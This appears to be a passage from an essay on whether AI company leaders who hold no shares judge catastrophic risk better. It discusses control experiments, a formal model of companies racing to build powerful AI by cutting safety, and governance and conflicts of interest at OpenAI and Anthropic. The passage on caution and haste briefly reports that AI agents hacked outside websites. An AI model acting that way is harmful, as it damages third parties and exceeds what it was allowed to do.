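Power could take the place of money even if the leader's desire for it never changes, because it is the only one of the two motives left. The desire could also grow because the money is gone. A founder who has given up a fortune may feel owed something in return, or may come to enjoy being admired for the sacrifice. Divesting removes one reason to take the risk in both cases, but in the second it also strengthens another.

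In the launch model's first case, giving up 5% of the shares made a reckless leader much more careful. To cancel that effect, the value the leader places on status would have to rise from $1 million to about $4.9 million. But when status was worth $10 million to the leader from the start, divesting barely helped, even though the desire for status had not grown. A leader who stays reckless after giving up shares is therefore weak evidence that power has taken the money's place.

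Better evidence would come from leaders whose financial stake changed for reasons outside their control while their authority stayed the same. If they would not give up more than before to keep that authority, their desire for it has not grown. An experiment could pay some people a flat fee and others a share of the result, then compare how much each group would sacrifice to stay in charge. The best-known experiments on control measure that sacrifice, but all the participants had money at stake. These experiments can show that people value control in addition to money, but not that people value it more when they have no financial stake.

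### What people pay to keep a decision

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) tested whether people would hand over a decision when doing so would earn them more. Pairs of participants, mostly students in Zurich, chose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid each player 10 points. Among the other 35, one was best for the first player, another was best for the second, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could pay for a chance to see all the cards, and a higher chance cost more. The first player began with the right to choose but could transfer it to the second before either of them searched. Whoever lacked the right could only recommend a card.

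In two versions of the game, the first player earned 40 points from their own best card and 35 from their partner's. First players had little to lose by transferring the choice, and doing so gave the partner more reason to search, so those who wanted to maximize their average earnings should always have transferred it. They did so only 35.5% of the time in one version and 42.7% in the other. Those who transferred the choice earned 30.4% and 44.5% more, respectively, than those who kept it.

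Fehr and colleagues asked players how much effort they expected from their partners. By their own estimates, players who kept the choice would have earned more by giving it up in 68% of cases in the first version and 92% in the second, so expecting a lazy partner does not explain most of these decisions. Even with practice, in a 50-round game with a larger reward for giving up the choice, players still kept it in more than 40% of the last 25 rounds.

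Players seem to have disliked being overruled. Some transferred the choice, found their own best card, and then saw their partner pick a different one. They were less likely to transfer the choice in the next round than players who had found nothing, even though being overruled did not change what the partner's card paid them. Fehr and colleagues suggest that people want to avoid regretting a decision to give up control, which would mean that someone can hold on to control without enjoying power.

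Between 30% and 50% of the players without control, depending on the version, made no effort to search, although a small effort was cheap and almost always worthwhile. If employees react in the same way, a chief executive who insists on making every decision will hear about fewer dangers, because people who expect to be overruled stop looking for them.

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much money control is worth to people. Participants first stated the minimum effort a partner would have to make before they would hand over a decision about a project. At that level of effort, keeping the decision and handing it over were equally attractive. Each option amounted to a lottery, with a given chance of a given payoff. The experimenters later asked the same people how much money each lottery was worth to them, without mentioning the earlier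 game.

On average, participants valued the lottery they got by handing over the decision 16.7% more than the one they got by keeping it. People who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the two equally. Someone who kept a decision worth $100 would therefore have needed about $117 to give it up. Risk aversion cannot explain the gap, because each participant's own valuation of the lotteries already reflects their dislike of risk.

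Most participants paid some premium for control, and the premium grew when more money was at stake. This suggests that control may still matter to people when a fortune is at stake, although even the largest sums in the experiment were tiny compared with the value of a company. Bartling and colleagues also mention the merger that Glaxo Wellcome and SmithKline Beecham planned in 1998, which would have been the largest ever. It collapsed because the top executives could not agree on who would control what. The companies merged two years later, after SmithKline Beecham's chief executive retired.

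People may value control without wanting power over anyone. In experiments in France and Japan, *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights* (2020) separated the desire for power from the desires for independence and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect. Self-reliance is a more sympathetic motive than a love of power, but it can be just as dangerous in someone who judges risk. A founder who trusts only his own judgment will resist an outside safety review for the same reason he resists handing over any other decision.

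### Does power make people bolder?

*Power, Optimism, and Risk-Taking* (Anderson and Galinsky, 2006) reported five studies suggesting that power makes people less cautious. In one, people in a powerful frame of mind were more willing to have sex without a condom. In another, negotiators who felt more powerful revealed more about what they wanted, which the other side could have exploited. People who felt powerful seemed to take more risks because they were more optimistic and saw less danger. If so, power would distort a leader's estimate of a risk much as a financial stake does, and would continue to do so after the leader sold the stake.

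The participants were students, although a press release on Newswise extended the findings to chief executives and heads of state. Many studies of this kind use priming, in which people write about a time they had power over someone else. Participants may guess what the experimenter expects and act accordingly, and few of them control anything that matters.

*The problem of demand effects in power studies* (Khademi, Schmid Mast and colleagues, 2021) compared priming with real power in an online experiment with 1,632 people. Some were primed by writing about a past experience. Others decided how to divide lottery tickets among five strangers, or watched someone else do it. Everyone then answered questions about their willingness to take risks and completed two risky tasks for real money. Power slightly increased the risks people said they would take but had no significant effect on either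 paid task. Priming made participants more likely to guess the hypothesis.

In two of the three studies in *Does the Sense of Power Influence Reputational Concern?*, priming failed even to make people feel more powerful. Lammers, Dubois and colleagues (2017) defend the method in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, arguing that it depends on how easily people can recall a suitable memory. That could explain some of the failures, but it also suggests that the effect is fragile.

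The largest review is more favourable to the theory. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), led by Tyler Sabey, combined 432 papers with almost 270,000 participants. Power was associated with more attention to rewards, more positive emotions and less inhibited behaviour. It increased attention to rewards more than it reduced attention to threats. But flaws shared by many studies also affect a review that combines them, and Khademi and colleagues cite a count in which more than half of the ways experimenters manipulated power were forms of priming. Their null result on paid choices is better evidence of how a brief experience of power affects risk-taking, though neither it nor the review establishes the effect of ten years as a chief executive.

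Organisations can also end up with bold leaders because bold people seek the job. *Power Motivations and Risk Preferences* (Ithurburn, Moore and Pedersen, 2025) found that people with a strong desire to dominate others were more likely to take risks and to expect good results from them. *Desire for status is positively associated with overconfidence* (Mayiwar, Løhre and colleagues, 2025) confirmed an earlier finding that people with a stronger desire for status tend to be more overconfident. A post with enormous influence and no shares might attract more such people than one that pays well, because influence is most of what it offers.

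### Votes without a matching share of the profits

Economists use the term private benefits of control for whatever a person gains from being in charge, apart from a share of the profits. In *Private Benefits of Control* (2004), Alexander Dyck and Luigi Zingales estimated their value from 393 sales of controlling blocks of shares in 39 countries. They compared the price the buyer paid per share with the market price just after the sale was announced. The premium for control averaged 14% of the value of the company's shares. It ranged from −4% in Japan to 65% in Brazil, and was below 3% in the United States.

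Much of this premium probably reflects financial gain. Someone who controls a company can make it buy from another business he owns, for example, and the premium tended to be lower where the law protected small shareholders better. The method also misses personal satisfactions that can't be sold, such as a founder's pride in the company he started. Bartling and colleagues note that Dyck and Zingales acknowledged they might underestimate the value of control for this reason. The low American figure therefore does not show that American founders care little about being in charge.

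Some founders keep control after selling most of their stake by issuing two classes of shares with different numbers of votes. Shares carry voting rights, which give power over the company, and cash-flow rights, which give a claim on its profits. Suppose a founder owns 10% of the shares, each with ten votes, and the public owns the rest, with one vote each. The founder then has about 53% of the votes, so nobody can outvote him. If he wastes $100 million of the company's money buying a business he has always wanted to own, his share of the loss is only $10 million.

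Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie studied American companies whose shares carry unequal votes in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009). The wider the gap between insiders' voting rights and their rights to the company's cash flow, the more chief executives were paid and the more often companies made acquisitions that reduced the value of their shares. The company's cash and its spending on buildings and equipment were also worth less to outside shareholders when the gap was wider.

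This is the closest field evidence to the case of a leader who gives up shares but stays in charge, and it can be explained without a growing desire for control. The founder in the example may want the acquisition no more than he would if he owned the whole company, but he now buys it because other people bear 90% of the cost. However, Masulis and colleagues measured harm to shareholders, not to the public. Companies also choose how to divide their votes, so founders who keep extra votes may have differed from other founders from the start.

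### Famous chief executives and one-dollar salaries

If status can replace money as a motive, a sudden rise in status might change how an executive behaves. Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate examined this in *Superstar CEOs* (2009), using awards such as those business magazines give to the best managers. Executives usually win after a run of success, and such runs tend to end with or without an award, so they compared winners with chief executives who had seemed about equally likely to win but had not.

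The winners' companies went on to perform worse than the others, while the winners themselves received more pay, wrote more books and sat on more outside boards. The decline in performance was strongest at companies where shareholders had little power over managers. These executives seem to have used their fame to pursue more fame and money elsewhere, at the expense of their main job. That is closer to Jensen and Meckling's worry about reduced effort than to an appetite for risk. Status and pay also rose together, which counts against the idea that status simply replaces money as a motive.

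Most chief executives who accept a salary of one dollar give up very little money, so they are a poor test of what happens when the money is gone. In *The Ruse of a One-Dollar CEO Salary* (2011), Gilberto Loureiro, Anil Makhija and Dan Zhang found that pay in shares and options made up for the missing salary. The executives who took these salaries tended to be wealthier, more influential and more overconfident than others. Larry Page and Sergey Brin, the founders of Google, took one-dollar salaries while each owned shares worth billions of dollars, with ten votes per share.

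A one-dollar salary can increase an executive's exposure to the share price, since it replaces a fixed payment with one that depends on results. The public may still see it as a sacrifice. A chief executive with no shares has given up much more, so executives paid one dollar offer little evidence about how such a person would behave. They do show why outsiders should ask what a leader still owns before admiring them for refusing a salary.

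### A race without money

Competition can reward risk even when none of the competitors wants to be rich. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first very powerful AI system. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its system works instead of causing a disaster.

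A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. At *e* = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two companies know each other's capability, and one leads by 0.3. If the leader chooses safety *s*, its rival can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − 0.3. Winning that way is worth about *s* − 0.3 to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival stays behind only if *s* is no higher than 0.3 ÷ *e*, so the leader cuts its safety to that level.

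| Enmity | Safety of the winning company | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 or less | 1 | 0% |

Profit is one possible source of enmity, because shareholders gain only if their own company wins. A chief executive may also want a place in history, or may believe that the competitor would misuse the technology. Suppose the rival's chief executive values winning at 100 and the other company's success at 40, which gives an enmity of 0.6. If 20 of the 100 came from shares, giving up the shares leaves values of 80 and 40, and enmity falls to 0.5. The chance of disaster falls from 50% to 40%, but the other motives still make the race very dangerous.

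The effect of divesting also depends on who divests. Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity, but the reasoning extends to teams that differ, and the result then depends on the enmity of the company behind. Suppose that company has an enmity of 0.6, while the chief executive in front has no shares and does not care who wins. The chief executive in front will still cut safety to 0.5, because the alternative is to let the rival win with a safety of 0.2. A greedy chief executive in that position would take the same 50% risk, so giving up shares changes nothing for the leader of this race.

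More competitors usually increase the danger. If no team knows anyone's capability, capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and enmity is at its maximum, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could lower the danger by merging or by building trust, which might let them agree not to cut safety at all. The model leaves out regulators and assumes that more safety always means less speed, so its percentages are not forecasts. But it shows why removing money from one company may reduce the danger less than an agreement between two companies would.

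### When power and status encourage care

A wish for status can also make a leader more cautious, because a catastrophe could ruin their reputation. In the launch model, a leader with no shares and $10 million of status to gain broke even at a 47.6% chance of failure when failure would cost them $1 million in reputation and career. When failure would cost $50 million, they broke even at 14.3%. Managers protected from takeovers had more freedom than most, and they used it to make their companies safer.

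As with salaried officials, fear of blame best deters decision-makers from causing harm that people would quickly notice and trace to them. It does little to stop them from slightly raising the chance of a disaster in the distant future, while a successful launch brings praise immediately.

Responsibility may restrain powerful people more directly. Anderson and Galinsky found that power had a weaker effect on risk-taking when the person felt responsible. Wei and Jiao (2025), in *权力接近−抑制行为理论*, a Chinese review of 154 papers, distinguished between feeling powerful and actually holding power. People who held power tended to feel more powerful, which made them bolder, but holding it also directly made them less bold. Real authority comes with duties that are absent when people only remember being in charge, which may be why laboratory studies of the feeling alone give a bleaker picture.

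Power may also strengthen good motives. In *Why power makes people bolder* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it magnifies tendencies people already have. Powerful people in the studies were more aggressive, but also more likely to help others and speak up. On this view, a person's character matters more once the money is gone, and it was probably hard to judge while the money was there.

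The biochemist Paul Berg showed that someone can put caution ahead of being first. In 1971 he planned to insert DNA from a virus that caused tumours in rodents into a type of bacteria that lives in the human gut. Success would have brought him scientific credit in a very competitive field. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher at another laboratory, telephoned to object that the bacteria might escape and infect people. Berg consulted other scientists, could not rule out the danger, and put off the experiment. In 1974 he and ten colleagues asked researchers everywhere to pause certain experiments of this kind, and they largely did until a 1975 conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on safety rules. Berg still won a Nobel Prize in 1980. Pollack did not work for Berg, so he could object without risking his job.

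## What has happened at OpenAI, whose chief executive holds no shares?

Sam Altman has run OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, since 2019 without directly owning any of its shares. His record shows what other stakes such a leader can keep and who can stop him. Nobody can know how he would have behaved with a large shareholding, so his record can't isolate the effect of owning no shares.

### Pay and shares

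At a US Senate hearing on AI in May 2023, Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most capable systems. Senator John Kennedy asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer its rules, and Altman replied that he loved his current job. Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. Altman said he was paid enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. When Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, Altman answered, "I'm doing this cuz I love it."

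OpenAI's tax filings, available in ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, support what he said about his pay. He received nothing from 2016 to 2018 and modest sums after that.

| Year | Pay | Other compensation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $24,143 | $3,957 | $28,100 |
| 2020 | $55,108 | $8,472 | $63,580 |
| 2021 | $58,333 | $8,459 | $66,792 |
| 2022 | $62,400 | $11,146 | $73,546 |
| 2023 | $64,957 | $11,044 | $76,001 |
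| 2024 | $65,638 | $48,036 | $113,674 |

OpenAI's roughly 4,000 employees, by contrast, received an average of $1.5 million each in stock-based pay in 2025 (Fore, 2026, *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*). Altman could afford to go without shares. Forbes put his wealth at $3.1 billion, most of it from other investments, and in 2024 he pledged to give away at least half.

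He does have a small indirect holding, which he did not mention to Kennedy in that exchange. Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run, invested in OpenAI, which gives him what he calls a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure" (Dina, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*). In 2024, OpenAI discussed giving him a stake of his own (Fortune, 2024), but in October 2026 he still held no shares directly.

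### Who controls OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit's board, to raise money from investors. It said at the time that only a minority of the board could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary, and that only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Altman told the *All-In* podcast in 2024 that he originally took no shares because the board needed a majority of disinterested directors.

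By the end of 2024, the nonprofit had nine directors, eight of whom it counted as independent, according to OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The nonprofit had also set up a Safety and Security Committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models.

In October 2025 the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must also pursue a stated public purpose. The Foundation kept control of the company and can appoint and remove its directors. The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed to the change on conditions. One requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security.

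That condition is meant to keep money from influencing the decision without requiring anyone to divest. It depends on directors setting aside interests they still have, and the company-valuation experiments suggest that this is hard to do.

The Foundation has no shareholders, but it has a large financial stake in OpenAI. At the end of 2025, it held about $167 billion in OpenAI interests, with $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). That made it the largest charity in the United States, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). If OpenAI's value fell by half, the Foundation would have over $80 billion less to give away.

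The Foundation's directors are in a similar position to the mayor in *Ward v. Monroeville*, who kept none of the fines but was responsible for his village's budget. A director who hopes to pay for medical research may find it hard to vote for a safety measure that would cost the Foundation tens of billions of dollars. The generous purpose could even make the conflict harder to notice. The Foundation has given away very little of this wealth so far, with grants of about $41 million in 2025.

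### Altman's other investments

Altman holds stakes in several companies that do business with OpenAI. At a trial in 2026, he valued his stake in Helion, which is developing nuclear fusion power, at $1.7 billion. He also had $633 million in the payments company Stripe and about $25 million in the chipmaker Cerebras, according to the Miami Herald's *Elon Musk loses case against Sam Altman over OpenAI's overhaul*. A supplier's shares can rise when OpenAI spends more, even if the spending is bad for OpenAI.

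Helion is an example. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in April 2026 that Altman had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in the company, which was running low on cash and had fallen behind on its technical promises. Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarises the report. The deal would have valued Helion at about $35 billion and raised the value of Altman's shares more than sixfold. He also asked SoftBank, a Japanese company that was about to invest $40 billion in OpenAI, to back Helion.

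Altman recused himself from OpenAI's formal decision on whether to invest in Helion, and OpenAI declined. But it agreed to a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of power from Helion by 2035, and Helion has cited the contract in talks with investors. Helion then sought a smaller sum at a valuation of $15 billion, still more than two and a half times its earlier valuation. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026.

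The recusal appears to have worked in one respect, since OpenAI turned down a deal that would have enriched its chief executive. Yet Altman had proposed it himself, to people whose careers depended on him. Some employees doubted Helion's technology but avoided the internal channel for discussing the deal because they feared their messages might end up in court. A federal official with a similar holding could not lawfully have recommended such a deal without a waiver, because the conflict-of-interest law covers advice as well as final decisions.

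In the summer of 2025, Altman also approached the rocket-maker Stoke Space and suggested that OpenAI buy it or take a controlling stake. His husband had invested in Stoke through the couple's family office. People close to OpenAI later said that the talks were no longer active. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it was backing Merge Labs, which develops links between brains and computers. Altman co-founded the company and sits on its board but owns none of it, so a rule that covered only financial stakes would not apply to his interest in its success.

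These reports led to two political inquiries. On 8 May 2026, James Comer, the Republican chairman of the House Oversight Committee (2026), wrote to Altman about possible conflicts of interest. He noted that Altman had invested $375 million in Helion in 2021. The letter requested documents and a briefing from one of OpenAI's legal officers by 22 May. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's personal investments face political scrutiny ahead of OpenAI's planned IPO* incorrectly reported that Comer had demanded Altman's testimony.

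Republican state attorneys general also asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to examine Altman's conflicts of interest before OpenAI sold shares to the public. The Decoder counted six attorneys general, while Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026) counted ten. They were worried about state pension funds, which would probably have to buy OpenAI's shares once the main stock indexes included them.

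The attorneys general treated Altman's lack of shares as part of the problem. They wrote that his finances had "only limited alignment with OpenAI's financial performance", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman’s Investments Face Scrutiny From Oversight Committee*. This is a standard argument from agency theory, and it makes sense for a pension fund. A large block of shares would make deals that favour his other companies less attractive to Altman, but it would also give him more to gain from a profitable product that endangered other people.

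Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, defended Altman in court as "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his ties to other companies. Taylor joined the board after it dismissed and reinstated Altman in November 2023, so his testimony is better evidence of what Altman disclosed later than of what the earlier directors knew. The new board set up an audit committee to review conflicts of interest, but OpenAI has not published the details of its safeguards.

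These facts are better evidence about self-dealing than about catastrophic risk. A chief executive can steer contracts to his own companies and still judge the dangers of AI well. The most likely connection between the two is that building data centres more slowly would reduce demand for electricity and chips, which might lower the value of Altman's shares in Helion and Cerebras.

### The dismissal of November 2023

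In June 2023 Altman told a Bloomberg conference that nobody should trust any one person with this technology, and that the board's power to fire him was important. Five months later, four of the six directors voted to remove him. Three of them, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, had no shares and received no pay as directors. The fourth was Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, who testified in 2026 that his equity was worth about $7 billion.

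The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. Business Today reports that directors were uneasy about how little they knew of his investments, and that some felt they could not tell how he might gain from deals he was negotiating for OpenAI, even though he held no shares in the company.

The four directors who removed Altman could not enforce their decision. Microsoft, which had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered him a job. Then 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him there unless the board resigned, according to *Sam Altman* (digidai, 2026). Sutskever, the only one of the four with a large stake, also signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Altman returned five days after his removal, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats.

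Many employees stood to lose a lot of money, because the dismissal threatened a deal in which they expected to sell some of their shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. But they also had other reasons to sign, so the letter alone cannot show how much the money mattered. The board had explained very little, colleagues were signing, and many employees admired Altman or thought the company would collapse without him.

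The directors' behaviour fits the case for disinterested decision-makers fairly well. With no shares to lose, they were willing to take a step that could have destroyed most of the company's value. According to the *New York Times*, Toner told executives that even the company's destruction could be consistent with its mission. An investor would be unlikely to reason that way.

It is less clear that the directors were judging danger when they dismissed Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for the new board. In its summary of the review, published in March 2024, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner said in a podcast that May that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. The two accounts may be compatible, because directors cannot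 judge danger if they cannot trust what they are told about safety.

The directors therefore mostly lacked the last of the four abilities that make someone trustworthy about risk, the ability to act on a warning. They had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but the company was worth little without the people loyal to him, so he did not need shares or votes to defeat the directors. Toner and McCauley later wrote in *The Economist* that a company's self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit. In this case, much of that pressure came from people other than the chief executive.

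The same pressure still limits what Altman can do. Stock-based pay equaled about 46% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025, and rivals compete hard for its researchers. If he halted a profitable product for safety reasons, he would not lose money on shares, but the staff who brought him back might leave.

### Greg Brockman's $30 billion

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped found the company with Altman and has worked beside him for most of its history but, unlike Altman, he took shares. At the 2026 trial he testified that they were worth close to $30 billion. The investments Altman listed at the same trial total about $2.4 billion. Even if their whole value rose and fell with OpenAI's, which is very unlikely, Altman would have less than a tenth as much at stake as Brockman.

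In a private journal entry from 2017, Brockman asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. The entry became public through the lawsuit that led to the trial, and OpenAI has said that its opponents quoted the journal out of context. Wanting to be rich is common among founders, and we can't infer anything from the entry about how Brockman would estimate the chance of a disaster.

Altman and Brockman mostly agree in public about how far to restrain AI, although they should disagree if shares strongly affected how leaders see risk. On 30 November 2026, The Next Web reported, they jointly proposed that AI companies set limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards. If such limits cut OpenAI's value by 10%, Brockman would lose about $3 billion, while Altman would lose almost nothing directly.

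This suggests that someone with a very large stake can still support restraint, but the evidence is weak because company leaders usually settle their differences before they publish a joint statement. Brockman may also expect the limits to do OpenAI little commercial harm, since they would bind competitors too. EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months earlier. A company whose growth has stalled has a commercial reason to want the whole industry to slow down.

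According to Comer's letter, Brockman also holds stakes in two start-ups that Altman backed and a percentage of Altman's family fund. These holdings may be small compared with $30 billion, but they mean that one of the people best placed to challenge Altman has financial ties to him.

### The struggle for control

In 2017 OpenAI's founders concluded that donations would not pay for the computers they needed, and began to argue about who would control a for-profit version. Elon Musk, a co-founder and the largest donor, first demanded 90% of it and later a majority, according to Altman's testimony as reported in *Jury throws out Musk case against OpenAI* (Taha, 2026). Musk and Altman both wanted to be chief executive.

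That September, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman. They told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match human abilities. They told Altman that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him, and asked whether AGI was really his main motivation. Musk left the board in February 2018.

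OpenAI had no shares in 2017, so Altman's wish to lead it cannot have come from giving them up. If his colleagues were right about how much he wanted the post, power was a motive from the start and did not later replace money. In the launch model, divesting barely helped when the leader already wanted power.

Musk sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the nonprofit's mission for personal gain. After a three-week trial, the jury took about two hours to find that he had waited too long to sue, and the judge dismissed his claims on 18 May 2026, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyers said they would appeal. Because the jury found that the suit came too late, it never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the mission.

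Altman testified that the founders had started OpenAI partly because they thought no single person should control AGI, however good that person's intentions. He had made a similar point in a blog post in April 2026, after someone threw an incendiary device at his house. He wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" dynamic that "makes people do crazy things", as PC Gamer's *It has a real 'ring of power' dynamic to it* reported. He explained that the ring was the idea of being the one to control AGI, not AGI itself. He called himself a flawed person, and said that OpenAI wanted a voice but not all the power. In August he warned again that a handful of companies or people might end up controlling AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026).

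Someone can sincerely fear concentrated power and still hurry to gain it first, because they think a worse person otherwise will. This is the enmity in Armstrong and colleagues' model. Altman's post describes well how it affects the people in a race, but offers no evidence that he is immune to it.

He was more direct about his motives in an interview that *Vanity Fair* published in October 2026. He said he used to be very motivated by money but there was no more "stuff" he wanted. Dina reports that when asked whether he did the job for power, he said this "would be closer to true". He then described the motive as having the most interesting and impactful job in the world, and leaving a mark on it.

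In the same interview, Altman called his decision not to take shares a mistake. He said that most people do not think about money as he does, and that lacking equity had been a "trust-destroying thing". This is surprising because public confidence is one of the main reasons to give up a stake. One explanation is that people understand what a shareholder wants, but look for a hidden motive when a leader turns down billions of dollars. In Altman's case, they can point to his outside investments or his own remarks about power.

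The trust Altman has lost may also have little to do with shares. In April 2026, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of him in the *New Yorker*. According to Mother Jones (2026), they had spoken to more than 100 people, most of whom described him as having an unrelenting drive for more power. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) reported that they also drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI research director, which they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

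Sutskever and Amodei have since founded competing companies, so their accounts call for some caution, and people who fell out with Altman may have been more willing to talk than others. However, the board made a similar complaint about his candour in 2023. In *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on AI, thezvi found the article mostly fair and read Altman's answer to whether people should trust him as still amounting to no. If the allegations are true, selling or refusing shares would not fix the problem, because a leader can mislead a board to keep control of a project as easily as to make money from it.

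### Caution and haste

OpenAI had been preparing to go public, possibly at a valuation of around $1 trillion. In September 2026, Altman ruled this out for the rest of the year. AI agents had recently hacked several outside websites, and Altman said the moment would be ill-advised "given everything happening with safety", according to *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026). He also said OpenAI had discussed pausing when its models reached new levels of capability, and had kept its complicated structure so it could make decisions against its shareholders' interests.

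A chief executive with $30 billion in shares might have found this delay harder to accept, since a listing would have made it easier to sell some of them. But OpenAI had other reasons to wait. The *New York Times* had reported in June that the company was leaning towards a delay, largely because SpaceX's shares had fallen soon after its listing. Markets were still unsettled in September. Waiting also let OpenAI postpone the disclosures about executives' dealings that the attorneys general wanted. And a company can put off selling shares without slowing its research.

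Altman told *Vanity Fair* that once OpenAI goes public, it will put its mission first even if the share price "falls a lot", and that it is ready to grow more slowly than it could. He owns almost no shares, so keeping this promise would cost him little. The promise may well be sincere, but employees and investors would lose money, and they showed in 2023 how much influence they have over the company.

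Other evidence suggests haste. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control very capable AI. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received anything close to that. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He had no obvious financial reason to say so, although he soon joined Amodei's company, Anthropic.

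OpenAI's position on regulation also seems to have shifted. Altman told the Senate in 2023 that companies should bear clear responsibility for harm, and called for licences and independent audits. In 2026 Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* criticised OpenAI's part in an Illinois bill as "a company writing rules to limit its own accountability". Altman holds no shares, so he would gain little financially from such limits, but they would still make OpenAI easier to run and finance.

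A quick release can be a careful choice. Altman told the senators that releasing weak systems early gives society time to understand them, whereas building a very powerful system in secret and releasing it all at once would go badly. If he is right, a company that holds everything back could increase the danger. The argument is less convincing as systems become more powerful, and it does not justify cutting short pre-release tests.

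Those tests did get shorter. Altman said in 2023 that OpenAI had spent well over six months checking GPT-4 after it finished training. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to assess some of its newest models. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, so care may not have fallen as much as testing time. Altman had no direct shareholding either time, so a change in his own stake cannot explain the difference. Competition is a likelier cause, since OpenAI had few serious rivals when it tested GPT-4 and several by 2025.

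## What do trustees without shares add at Anthropic?

Dario Amodei and the other co-founders of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, own shares worth billions of dollars. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust own none, and they choose most of the company's directors. They gain nothing if Anthropic releases a profitable but dangerous product, so they should find it easier than an investor would to appoint directors willing to block its release.

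Anthropic explained in 2023 why it created the Trust. It expected AI to have unprecedented effects on the general public, who cannot bargain with the company as its customers can. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors may weigh those effects against profit. But under ordinary company law only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so directors have little reason to use that freedom. The Trust was meant to make a majority of directors answer to someone besides shareholders.

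### How the Trust works

The Trust has five seats, four of them filled in October 2026. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the trustees as Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist.

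Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023, of whom only Shah remains. Trustees now appoint their own successors by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board, according to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), which draws on the final prospectus for the company's stock market listing in November 2026. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they can renew indefinitely. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic said that trustees own no equity and are paid only for their time and service.

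Trustees without shares may still hope for a job at Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the Trust in August 2026 to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Nothing public suggests that the prospect of this job affected his judgment as a trustee. But patent examiners were more lenient towards firms that later hired them, and a trustee who wanted to work at Anthropic would have a similar reason to stay on good terms with its managers. A waiting period between the two roles would weaken that reason.

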